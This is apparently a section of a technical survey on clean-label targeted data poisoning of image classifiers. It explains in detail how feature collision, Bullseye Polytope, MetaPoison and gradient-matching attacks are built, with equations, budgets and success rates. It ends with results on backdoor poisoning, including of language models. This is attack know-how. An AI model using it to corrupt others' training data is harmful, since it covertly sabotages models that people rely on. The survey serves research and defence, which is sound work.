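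In the experiments, the victim started with a network pre-trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a new last layer on 500 others, of which five (1%) were poisoned ships. The attacker targeted 50 frog images, one at a time, with perturbations capped at a loose 25.5/255, and made the poisons using 18 surrogate networks of six architectures. The researchers tested the poisons on networks of those six architectures with different weights and on two architectures the attacker had not used. Feature collisions made with the same surrogates never succeeded more than 50% of the time, while Convex Polytope came close to or exceeded that rate on most of the networks.

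When the victim trained all layers, Convex Polytope almost never worked. It failed every time on ResNet-50, even though the attacker's surrogates included that architecture, and did best on the smaller ResNet-18, which they did not include. Zhu, Huang and colleagues suggest that networks that generalise better are also better at learning to tell the poisons from the target. Surrounding the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% for every architecture used as a surrogate. GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from those of the surrogates, remained very hard to attack.

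### Bullseye Polytope: moving the target to the centre

Convex Polytope's loss is zero once the poisons enclose the target, so the optimization doesn't improve them further. The target therefore tends to end up just inside the edge of the enclosed region. Suppose that, along some line in the surrogate's feature space, the poisons lie at 0 and 10 and the target at 0.5. If the victim's extractor puts the target one unit lower, it falls outside. A target at 5 would stay inside after a shift of almost five units.

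*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed this by setting all the weights to $1/k$, so that the attack keeps pulling the average of the poisons towards the target. This also removes the search for weights, which took about 15 of the 17 hours that Convex Polytope needed to make five poisons.

To test whether centring caused the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed but unequal weights. Success generally rose as the weights became more equal, especially on architectures that the attacker had not used, which suggests that fixing the weights was not enough by itself.

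They repeated the frog-and-ship experiments with a version that averages three rounds of dropout in each step. With a frozen extractor, its success rate averaged 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's over the course of the attack, and it took 88 minutes instead of 1,002. When the victim trained all layers, its success rate was 26.75 points higher, and it took 98 minutes instead of 1,180. Neither attack had much effect on clean accuracy.

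In shorter runs of the basic version, with a frozen extractor and 500 training images, the success rate was 28% with three poisons, 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. Raising the cap on pixel changes from 0.01 to 0.03 of the full range increased the rate from 4.5% to 33%, but it never exceeded 43%, even at a cap of 0.3. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the attack mostly failed when clean frogs in the training set lay close to the target. The victim's model then sometimes classified even the poisons as frogs. With five poisons, it labelled only 84% of them as ships, so the condition behind the geometric guarantee often did not hold.

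The success rate also depended on the classes. It averaged 40.83% over all 90 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, with five targets per pair, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships.

### The three attacks under equal conditions

The original experiments differed in networks, budgets and limits, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first recreated the collision attack with 50 blended poisons and got a 92% success rate. They then changed one condition at a time from this baseline. Replacing the small AlexNet with a ResNet-18 lowered the rate to 4%, limiting the pixel changes to 8/255 lowered it to 7%, and using a more standard training procedure, with random cropping and flipping, lowered it to 51%.

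They then ran all the attacks on the same targets with a cap of 8/255. In the CIFAR-10 tests with a frozen extractor, the victim trained the last layer on 2,500 images, of which 25, or 1%, were poisons. In the tests from a random start, 500 of the 50,000 images were poisons, also 1%. Tiny ImageNet is a larger collection with 200 classes, and the attacker could alter 250 of its images. The table gives success rates in percent.

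| Victim | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frozen extractor known to the attacker | 22 | 33 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen extractor of another architecture | 7 | 7 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, all layers trained from a random start | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, frozen extractor known to the attacker | 49 | 14 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, frozen extractor of another architecture | 2 | 1 | 10.5 |
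| Tiny ImageNet, all layers trained from a random start | 4 | 0 | 44 |

Exact knowledge of the extractor makes the largest difference. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 poisons on another ResNet-18 with different weights, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 10%. It was designed to work on unknown networks, but here the attacker had only one surrogate instead of 18, and a much tighter cap.

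Convex Polytope is not consistently better than simple collisions. It does worse on Tiny ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has more poisons. With 250 poisons among the 2,500 images, a very large budget of 10%, collisions succeeded 93% of the time and Convex Polytope 49%. With that budget, collisions made against several networks at once succeeded 69% of the time on architectures other than the attacker's usual one.

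An attack's success can also depend on training set size, even when the percentage of poisoned images is fixed. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% but enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 2,500 to 50,000 images, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 33% to 4%, while that of feature collision stayed about the same (22% and 18%).

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) repeated two of these attacks in *SAGE* to test a defence. With 500 poisons and a known extractor, collisions succeeded in 15%, 25% and 35% of 20 trials as the cap rose from 8/255 to 16/255 and 22/255. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100%. Clean accuracy was about 94.6% in every case, so a victim checking only that figure could not have told the two attacks apart.

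The results are less clear when the network is trained from random initialization. On CIFAR-10, none of the three attacks is very effective, and attacks that need no collision do better. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, and Han and colleagues measured 30% in 20 trials. Both figures contradict the claim that such poisons work only on pre-trained networks, although the attack's inventors did not design it for training from scratch.

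### How realistic the assumptions are

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain (2025)* notes that attacks of this kind usually require detailed knowledge of the model, substitute data or heavy computation. The first requirement is easier to meet than it sounds because, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, an attacker can collect a range of the public networks that victims usually start from and make poisons that collide with the target in all of them.

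Placing enough poisons may be harder. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied 5 to 14 per class. In their CIFAR-10 test with a frozen extractor, the attacker controls 10% of the base class, so someone who controls one popular website might barely be able to place that many. With 1,000 classes, however, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the whole set.

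The attacker also has to know the exact target image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target horizontally after training, the success rate fell from 92% to 7% for collisions and from 88% to 40% for Convex Polytope.

Aghakhani and colleagues addressed this by centring the poisons on the average features of several photographs of the same object. They used pictures of cars on a turntable, taken every three to four degrees, and measured success only on angles the attacker had not used. With a frozen feature extractor, using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate by over 16 percentage points, to just under 50%, and the attack still needed only five poisons. When the victim trained all layers, the gain was 12 points.

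## Targeted poisoning when the whole network is trained

A collision helps the attacker only if the victim's trained network still gives the poison and the target nearly the same features. When the victim trains from random parameters, the attacker has no fixed feature space to aim at, and collision attacks on CIFAR-10 almost always fail. Two attacks from 2020 focus on the training process instead. MetaPoison simulates a few steps of the victim's training, while gradient matching controls the direction in which the poisons push the parameters. In both, the attacker changes the poisons only slightly, keeps their correct labels, and does not modify the target.

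### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

To find the best poisons exactly, an attacker would have to trace their effect through the victim's whole training run. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, traced it through only two steps. The attacker takes a surrogate network with parameters $\theta_0$ and computes

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_0; P), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_1; P),$$

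where $L$ is the training loss on the clean images and the poisons $P$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker then changes the poisons' pixels slightly, in the direction that lowers $\ell(\theta_2; x_t, y_b)$, the target's loss under the base class, and repeats the procedure.

Poisons made this way with one surrogate were ineffective, because they were fitted to that one network at one point in its training. Huang, Geiping and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages of training and averaged the target's loss over them. Between updates to the poisons, they trained each surrogate for one more pass through the data, restarting it from new random parameters when it reached the end of its training schedule. Without the restarts, the success rate in one test fell from 60% to 51%. Looking anywhere from two to nine steps ahead worked about equally well, but one step was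 too few.

Two steps of training on the poisons are not enough to make a model misclassify the target. Optimising the poisons lowered the surrogate models' average loss from about 9 to about 4, but on the scale used in the experiment, success requires a loss below zero. The attack relies on the poisons giving the victim model the same small push towards misclassification throughout its training.

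The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value plus a slight colour shift. For each pair of classes, the researchers attacked ten target images and trained six victim networks per target from random starts. When poisons made up 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. Feature collisions never succeeded under the same conditions. The success rate fell most when the share of poisons dropped from 1% to 0.1%, but even one altered dog image among 50,000 images occasionally made a small residual network, ResNet20, misclassify the target. Overall accuracy hardly changed until poisons reached 10% of the training set.

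The attack can work when only some of the poisons enter the victim's training data. Huang, Geiping and colleagues made 5,000 poisons together and used a random 500 of them, which worked better than 500 poisons made as a complete set. They suggest that the optimisation may be easier with more images to adjust. The attack doesn't need poisons from the base class. When they altered images from all ten classes, with a total budget of 10%, the victim misclassified a target bird as the chosen class 40–50% of the time.

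### Gradient matching: a push in the right direction

If attackers could do anything, they would simply add the target to the training set under the wrong label. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, looked for correctly labelled images that have the same effect on training. At each step, an example affects the parameters only through its gradient. The attacker therefore alters the poisons until their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target. With $g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_t, y_b)$ for the target and $g_P$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients, the attacker minimises

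$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_P}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. The attacker computes it on a single network already trained on clean data, whose parameters stay fixed.

A two-parameter classifier shows why fitting such poisons changes the prediction for the target. Suppose each image has two features, $a$ for ears and $b$ for a faint texture, and the classifier labels an image "dog" if $\theta_1 a + \theta_2 b$ is positive. In the clean training set, $a$ is $+1$ for 88% of the dogs and 12% of the frogs, and $-1$ for the others, while $b$ is always 0. Logistic regression on these images gives about $\theta = (2, 0)$ and classifies 88% of them correctly.

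The target is a frog with $a = -1$ and $b = 1.5$. Its score is $-2$, so the model gives "dog" a probability of 12%. Training on any image labelled "dog" pushes the parameters along that image's $(a, b)$, so training on the target with this false label would push them along $(-1,\, 1.5)$. The attacker has a rather unclear picture of a dog at $(0.2,\, 0)$. Training on this picture pushes the parameters partly the opposite way, and the cosine between the two directions is $-0.55$. Adding some of the texture moves the picture to $(0.2,\, 1)$ and raises the cosine to 0.71.

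Now the victim trains on the clean images and copies of this poison. The clean images hold $\theta_1$ near 2, because any other value would fit them worse. They have no texture, so they do not affect $\theta_2$, and the poisons push it up:

| $\theta_2$ | Probability of "dog" for the poison | Probability of "dog" for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12% |
| 1.33 | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 92% | 73% |

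The poison does show a dog, so the model has learned a correct label for it, but as a result it now misclassifies the frog. Its predictions on clean images are the same as before. If the poisons make up 1% of the training set and the step size is 1, the target reaches 50% after about 550 steps. In a real training set, some clean frogs would share the texture and hold $\theta_2$ back.

The same reasoning applies to a larger network as long as each step is small. A training step of size $\alpha$ changes the target's loss under the base class by approximately

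$$-\alpha\; g_t \cdot \nabla L(\theta),$$

so the loss falls whenever the training gradient and the target's gradient are less than 90 degrees apart. Geiping and colleagues proved that, if the angle stays clearly below 90 degrees from some point on and the steps are small enough, training approaches a point where the gradient of the target's loss is zero. That is weaker than proving that the attack succeeds, since such a point need not give the target the wrong label.

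The condition on the angle is also strong, because the attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of parameters and the victim passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues measured the average cosine in two ResNet-18s during training, one on poisoned data and one on clean data. With poisoned data, it was small but stayed positive throughout. With clean data, it started positive and then turned negative, so ordinary training was pushing the target away from the wrong class.

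### Success rates and cost

In the main CIFAR-10 test, Geiping and colleagues altered 500 images, 1% of the training set, by up to 16/255. They chose ten targets at random and trained eight new ResNet-18 networks for each. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 80 runs. In one comparison, poisoning lowered clean accuracy from 92.22% to 92.08%.

Victims normally crop and flip images at random during training. The attack succeeded 32.5% of the time when the attacker ignored this, and 91.25% when the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poisons. Matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions worked less well (61.25%).

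Geiping and colleagues also tested the collision objectives within their own procedure and compared them with MetaPoison. The table gives success rates in percent for victims trained from a random start, with a poisoning budget of 1% of the whole training set.

| Attack | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25 | 90.00 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75 | 3.75 |
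| Feature collision | 52.50 | 1.25 |
| MetaPoison | 35.00 | 42.50 |

The cap on pixel changes was 32/255 for the small network and 16/255 for ResNet-18. MetaPoison used 16/255 for both because it did worse with the looser cap. Collisions can therefore work without a pretrained extractor if the network is shallow and the changes are large. With only ten targets, the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the gap on ResNet-18 is too wide to be chance.

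Gradient matching also takes much less computation. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet for a ResNet-18, while their attack took less than four hours of processor time and used a publicly available network. With 0.05% of ImageNet's training images altered by up to 8/255, ResNet-18s trained from scratch misclassified eight of ten targets, with only one victim network trained per target.

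The 0.05% budget covers about half of the base class, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size and the attacker alters images from only one of them. A budget of 0.1%, which Geiping and colleagues used in several tests, covers practically the whole class. In another test, the victim trained on a random half of the data, which included only about half of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When the victim trained on 30% of the data, it succeeded in three of five.

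Both teams tried their attacks on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a network on uploaded data without revealing its design. MetaPoison succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Gradient matching was tried on one ImageNet target with a very loose cap of 32/255. The wrong label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs and ranked first in one of them.

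Later work has tried to use fewer poisons. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) notes that gradient matching needs several hundred to flip one CIFAR-10 image reliably. The attacker usually starts from random images of the base class, but someone who uploads pictures to the web can choose any they like. Souri and colleagues had an image generator produce new pictures of the base class, steering it slightly towards images whose gradients already matched the target's. They then applied gradient matching to these pictures and kept the best. They report much higher success rates with far fewer poisons. Gradient matching without this step remains a standard test for defences, and Han and colleagues used it in 2026.

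### Poisons that do not collide with the target

The earlier attacks had to move poisons to the target's position in feature space or surround it. To see whether MetaPoison did the same, Huang, Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of the poisons and the target in two dimensions. They first examined a successful attack with five poisons on a pretrained network that the victim continued to train. The poisons did not overlap with the target or lie among the other images of its class, yet after training the target had crossed the boundary into the base class.

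A projection of this kind can make distant points look close, but not the reverse, so the gaps in the plot between the poisons and the target are real.

A second case, with 50 poisons and a network trained from scratch, showed that the features still matter. As training went on, the network separated the two classes but moved the target steadily towards the wrong one. The poisons lay on the side of the base class nearest the target's class. In the earlier layers they were among images of the target's class, and they and the target joined the base class only in the last convolutional layer. Huang, Geiping and colleagues conclude that the poisons take on features similar to the target's without coinciding with it. These plots show individual successful attacks, so they establish that a collision is unnecessary, but they don't establish how poisons usually work. Geiping and colleagues also found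 no collision in a ResNet-18 poisoned by gradient matching.

The two-parameter example is consistent with this, since the poison and the target share a texture but differ in the other feature and stay 1.3 units apart. A deep network's gradients have a component for every parameter in every layer, so two images have many more ways to push the parameters in similar directions.

### From one target to several

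Both methods can attack several targets at once, but a single error is much easier to cause. With a fixed budget of 1%, gradient matching succeeded on 90% of single targets, 65% of targets attacked in pairs and 36% of targets attacked in fours. With 16 targets and a budget of 4%, the rate was 18%, or about three misclassified images per attack. The targets were unrelated images, so each had its own gradient for the poisons to match.

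Huang, Geiping and colleagues turned MetaPoison into an availability attack by averaging the loss over random test images, but it added only a few percentage points of error. Lu and colleagues adapted gradient matching for the same purpose, and poisons amounting to 3% of the clean set lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.01 points. With a third as many poisons, a targeted attack caused a chosen image to be misclassified nine times out of ten.

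### The 2021 benchmark

The 2021 version of Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark included gradient matching in its tests on networks trained from a random start. On CIFAR-10, the attacker used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and the victims were a ResNet-18 and two networks of other designs. With the benchmark's budget of 1% and cap of 8/255, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of 100 trials. Every other attack tested, including two backdoor attacks, succeeded in less than 3%. The benchmark did not include MetaPoison.

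The drop from 90% to 26% has several causes. Geiping and colleagues ran their attack on the same benchmark and succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNet-V2, which has a similar design, and 8% on VGG11. Much of the drop on ResNet-18 probably comes from the tighter cap. The rest comes from victims whose design the attacker did not know. An attacker can partly make up for this by using surrogates of each design. With two of each, six in total, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35% and the average to about 41%.

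On Tiny ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded in 8 of 25 trials (32%) and Bullseye Polytope in 11 of 25 (44%), which does not establish a difference. It is harder to explain why Bullseye Polytope works there at all, since it succeeded in only 2% of trials on CIFAR-10. The poisoning budgets may be part of the reason. The attacker altered a smaller share of the dataset on Tiny ImageNet (0.25%, compared with 1% on CIFAR-10), but a larger share of the base class (half, compared with a tenth), because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

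### Which images an attacker can flip

Success rates vary widely between targets, which averages like these don't show. Huang, Geiping and colleagues had already noticed that success depended more on the particular image than on the pair of classes. In Xu and colleagues' 900 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 planes, the average success rate was 78.94%, but attacks on some planes succeeded every time while attacks on others often failed.

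Xu and colleagues tried to predict such differences without running any attack. They suspected that an image is easy to flip if an ordinary network keeps changing its mind about it during training. To measure this, they trained $M$ networks on clean data from different random starts, for $N$ passes each, and counted how often the prediction for the image was right:

$$\text{EPA}(x_t) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } x_t}{M \times N}$$

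Each network makes one prediction for an image after each pass, so there are $M \times N$ predictions per image. The image's *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA) is the fraction of these that are correct. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 networks and 40 passes, so an image classified correctly 3,600 times out of 4,000 has an EPA of 0.9.

For each class, they attacked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, trying all nine base classes. This took 72,000 training runs. Among planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones. For example, attacks on three car images with EPAs of 0.999, 0.678 and 0.028 succeeded 22%, 90% and 99% of the time, respectively.

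Clean networks nearly always misclassify the car with an EPA of 0.028. If a clean network already labels it a truck, an attacker who wants that label needs no poison. Because a network gives each image only one label, this can happen for at most one of the nine base classes, so such cases could add at most 11 points to a success rate. The gap between steady and unsteady planes is four times as large.

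However, the choice of extreme groups exaggerates how well the measure works for a typical image. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was $-0.51$ for Bullseye Polytope but only $-0.14$ for gradient matching. EPA is therefore better at picking out unusually hard targets than at ranking ordinary ones.

EPA can reveal differences in vulnerability that don't show in the finished network's confidence. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of plane images, both of which clean networks classified correctly with over 99% confidence by the end of training. Attacks meant to get them misclassified as birds succeeded 47% of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time in the group with an average of 0.925. Two images can therefore look equally safe at the end of training even though the network's prediction took much longer to settle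 for one of them.

### Smaller budgets and another dataset

At a 1% budget, many images, including those of dogs, are so easy to flip that steadiness makes little difference. Xu and colleagues used dogs to test smaller budgets. The table gives success rates in percent and budgets as a share of the whole set.

| Budget | Steady dogs | Unsteady dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| 0.75% | 96.3 | 100.0 |
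| 0.5% | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| 0.25% | 58.8 | 95.0 |
| 0.1% | 26.3 | 66.2 |

With 50 poisons (the last row), an attack on an unsteady dog image still had about a two-in-three chance of success. Adding more poisons did not always make attacks on steady images succeed. In another test, with the ten steadiest images, the success rate was 64% at a budget of 1% and stayed between 70% and 78% at budgets from 1.5% to 5%.

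EPA failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the least steady images were the hardest to flip. For one base class, gradient matching with a budget of 0.05% succeeded on 66% of attempts against the steadiest images, 84% against those in the middle and 25% against the least steady. For another, the rates were 78%, 94% and 53%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. They argue that with only 500 training images per class, the networks' predictions fluctuate for reasons unrelated to how close an image lies to a boundary. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a defender with many classes cannot rely on EPA for now.

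### How few poisons could be enough

EPA also doesn't depend on which wrong class the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues therefore changed the parameters of a trained clean network directly, in one step along the gradient toward classifying the target as the base class. Their *poisoning distance* is the smallest step that flips the target's classification. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the easiest base class for attackers had a shorter average distance than the hardest one.

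The step also yields a complete set of parameters, $w_p$, that misclassifies the target. Xu and colleagues applied Lu and colleagues' threshold to $w_p$ to find the poisoning budget below which training cannot converge to exactly those parameters. Averaged over the targets in each class, the thresholds ranged from 0.043% to 0.336%, or about 20 to 170 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

These figures depend on a constant that Xu and colleagues print differently from Lu and colleagues. For $c$ classes, Lu and colleagues derived

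$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{w_p \cdot g_{clean}(w_p)}{W\!\left(\frac{c-1}{e}\right)},$$

where $W(z)$ is the number $w$ that satisfies $w e^w = z$. With two classes the constant is $W(1/e) \approx 0.28$, the value for ordinary logistic regression, and with ten it is about 1.10. Xu and colleagues print $W(c - 1/e)$, which gives 0.76 for two classes and 1.72 for ten. Only the original form agrees with the two-class case, so theirs is probably a misplaced bracket. If their program contained the same slip, the correct thresholds would be 1.56 times as high, from about 0.07% to 0.53%.

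Either range is far below the thresholds for availability poisoning. Lu and colleagues edited a ResNet-18's parameters so that it lost 21.69 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the ten-class constant, the threshold for those parameters is about 33% of the clean set, at least 60 times the thresholds for single targets. The thresholds differ because clean training ends where the gradient of the clean data is close to zero. Parameters that misclassify one image can be close to that point, where the clean gradient is still small and a few poisons might balance it. The clean gradient is much larger at parameters that misclassify a fifth of all images, so balancing it takes many more poisons.

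For a deep network, a poisoning budget that meets the threshold is necessary but not sufficient for reaching $w_p$, because the threshold accounts for only the last layer. It also allows poisons with any pixel values, whereas a clean-label attacker has to keep pixel changes within a small cap.

The threshold is also not a minimum budget for flipping the target, since other parameters may misclassify the same image and be easier to reach. For dogs, the base class with the highest success rate had an average threshold of 0.25%, and the one with the lowest success rate had 0.10%, although a higher threshold should mean a lower success rate. A single altered dog image, only 0.002% of the training set, occasionally fooled a ResNet20.

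## Does over-parameterisation explain the difference?

*Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* attributes the two kinds of poisoning to different weaknesses. Availability poisoning works because training is sensitive, so a small shift in the training examples can produce a very different decision surface. Targeted poisoning works because deep networks are over-parameterised, so the decision surface can take intricate shapes near the chosen inputs. The 2023 paper takes the point about sensitivity from Li and colleagues and adds the one about over-parameterisation in a short comparison with other attacks. Its experiments concern backdoors.

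Over-parameterisation partly explains the difference, because spare capacity can help a model misclassify one input without misclassifying others. But targeted attacks also succeed on models with little spare capacity, and a network with plenty can learn to separate the poisons from the target, which can make the attack fail.

Both kinds of attack exploit sensitivity, so it does not distinguish them either. Slight changes to every CIFAR-10 image reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%, which fits the explanation. But gradient matching slightly changes only 1% of the images and still makes the model misclassify the target most of the time.

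For over-parameterisation to explain targeted poisoning, three things have to be true:

- The model can fit the poisons without giving up the clean examples.
- The resulting exception stays local, so that other predictions hardly change.
- The target lies inside the exception.

### Fitting the poisons and the clean data together

In the dog-versus-fish experiment, the last layer had 2,048 weights and the victim trained it on 1,801 examples, including one poison. Giving every example a chosen score means solving 1,801 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns. If no example's features are a linear combination of the others', a solution exists for any choice of scores, including scores that match wrong labels. The layer can then fit the poison without fitting the clean examples any worse.

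By the same count, a harmless outcome is also possible. Adding the target with its true label gives 1,802 equations, still fewer than the unknowns. Unless the target's features exactly match the poison's or some combination of the training examples', some last layer gives the poison its assigned label and the target its correct one. Training did not end at such a layer in any of the 1,099 attacks, so capacity makes the attack possible but does not by itself determine whether it succeeds.

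### How an exception stays local

*Benign overfitting* occurs when a model fits wrong labels exactly and still does well on new inputs. An invented example shows how this can happen and how an attacker can use it.

A classifier computes a weighted sum of one informative feature, which is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for frogs, and 10,000 uninformative ones, each $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ at random. The informative feature has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0, so dogs score 1 and frogs score $-1$. The attacker adds a poison with a dog's informative feature but the label "frog". To fit the poison, training has to lower its score from 1 to $-1$.

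Suppose the clean images fix the informative feature's weight at 1. The smallest change to the other weights that fits the poison is then $-0.02$ times the poison's uninformative features. The squares of those features add up to 100, so the poison's score changes by $-0.02 \times 100 = -2$.

A new image matches the poison on about half of the uninformative features, so the matches and mismatches nearly cancel and the image's score typically changes by only 0.02. With $D$ uninformative features, the typical change is $2/\sqrt{D}$. With only four, it would be 1, as large as the contribution of the informative feature, and fitting the poison would spoil many other predictions. In this example, therefore, extra parameters do limit the poison's effect on other images.

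The attacker's task is to create a resemblance between the poison and the target, which is a dog. Here the two agree on 80% of the uninformative features, so the target's score changes by $-0.02 \times 60 = -1.2$, from 1 to $-0.2$, and the classifier labels it a frog.

Other weights would fit the poison and leave the target's score at exactly 1, and they require a change only 25% larger than the smallest change that fits the poison. Training does not reach them because each step on the poison moves the weights along the poison's own features, and no training example counteracts the effect on the target. Whether the target is misclassified therefore depends on the features it shares with the poison and on which of many possible solutions training reaches.

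Models need some ability to memorise for ordinary work. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) cite research on the "long tail" of natural data, according to which a large share of examples are atypical and a model has to memorise them to generalise well. For example, a frog photographed from an odd angle may have only one similar image in the training set, and a network that memorises that image is more likely to recognise the frog. A poisoned example that resembles a chosen input can influence how the network classifies that input in the same way.

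### When capacity protects the target

When all of a network's layers are trained, its capacity can also make the attack harder. This is why a single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer. The success rate rose steadily as they increased the number of poisons, made from different base images, from 1 to 70. In their explanation, the variety kept their "moderately-sized network" from learning features that separated the target from all the poisons. If they are right, the attack succeeded because the network's capacity was limited.

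Whether extra capacity helps the victim seems to depend on how the attack works. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, feature collisions, which rely on shared features, often worked on a small convolutional network but almost never on a ResNet-18, although the cap on changes was also tighter for the ResNet-18. Gradient matching worked about equally well on both networks.

### Targeted attacks on simpler models

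The focused attack blocked many of its target emails even though SpamBayes cannot adjust its word scores jointly to fit every training email.

The last layer of a ResNet-18 is a clearer test, because learning theory has an exact measure of its flexibility. The *VC dimension* of a class of classifiers, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split some set of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen.

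A flat boundary in ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature space has a VC dimension of 513. A victim who freezes the extractor and trains only the last layer on 2,500 images therefore cannot fit every possible labelling of them, so the trained part is not over-parameterised. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 85% of the time under those conditions. However, the frozen extractor belongs to a large network, and its complexity may explain why two very different images can have similar features.

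The earlier classifier, which used ears and texture, is even simpler. With two weights, it could not fit all of its clean training images, yet an attacker could make it misclassify one frog by using a texture that none of those images had.

### Unused directions

Manoj and Blum give this idea a precise form in their theory of backdoors. They define *memorisation capacity* as the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which a class of classifiers can assign labels in any combination while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. (The definition allows mistakes on ordinary inputs only if those inputs have probability zero.)

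Suppose ordinary inputs vary in only $s$ of $d$ dimensions. The memorisation capacity of linear classifiers is then at least $d - s$, because the attacker can attach a label to each unused direction. The classifier of ears and texture has $d = 2$ and $s = 1$, which leaves one direction free. (The theory assumes that some classifier labels all clean data correctly, so it does not strictly apply to that example, though the idea is similar.) If the ordinary data fill a convex region, the capacity is zero, because a flat boundary cannot move without changing the class of some ordinary inputs. This agrees with the two-dimensional experiments on subpopulations, where a group in the middle of a cluster was hard to attack.

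A classifier with more flexible boundaries can fit exceptions even when the data fill the space. Manoj and Blum consider inputs between 0 and 1 and classifiers that can switch class up to $d$ times over that range. If the true labels switch $s$ times, the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, since each exception uses one switch to begin and another to end. For example, if the true labels switch once, a classifier with seven switches has room for three exceptions.

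"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" proves that a backdoor is possible exactly when the memorisation capacity is above zero for the triggers available to the attacker. This capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, but it can be zero even when the VC dimension is large, as with a linear classifier in 1,000 dimensions whose data fill a convex region. Model size therefore limits how many exceptions a model can learn, but the actual number also depends on the data.

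Applying this to targeted poisoning is an inference. A trigger can move an input far from ordinary data, but a target is an ordinary input, so the attacker has to find some way in which it differs from the clean examples around it.

### Experiments on model size

The closest experimental tests also concern backdoors. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) took two pretrained networks of different sizes and trained them on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of test images containing the trigger that each network assigned to the attacker's class. Budgets are shares of the whole training set.

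| Budget | Passes through the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6 | 72.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6 | 80.7 |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0 | 94.4 |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9 | 95.1 |

The larger network learned the backdoor better every time. It was also 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate on clean images, so it may simply learn any pattern better. Both networks have far more parameters than training images, so the comparison shows an effect of size among over-parameterised networks but gives little evidence about networks that are not over-parameterised.

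Cinà and colleagues used support vector machines to vary flexibility over a wider range. They changed the strength of *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and how curved the boundary could be. They tested how readily each classifier learned the backdoor by gradually raising the weight of the poisons in the training loss from 0 to 1 and measuring the loss on test images with the trigger. Flexible classifiers learned the trigger while the poisons still had little weight, whereas strongly regularised ones learned it slowly. Some settings combined high clean accuracy with a weak backdoor, but there were fewer of these when the trigger was larger or more visible.

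*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that backdoor attacks worked better and more consistently on larger models, up to 30 million parameters. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a fixed number of poisoned samples worked about equally well on language models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models also saw more clean data.

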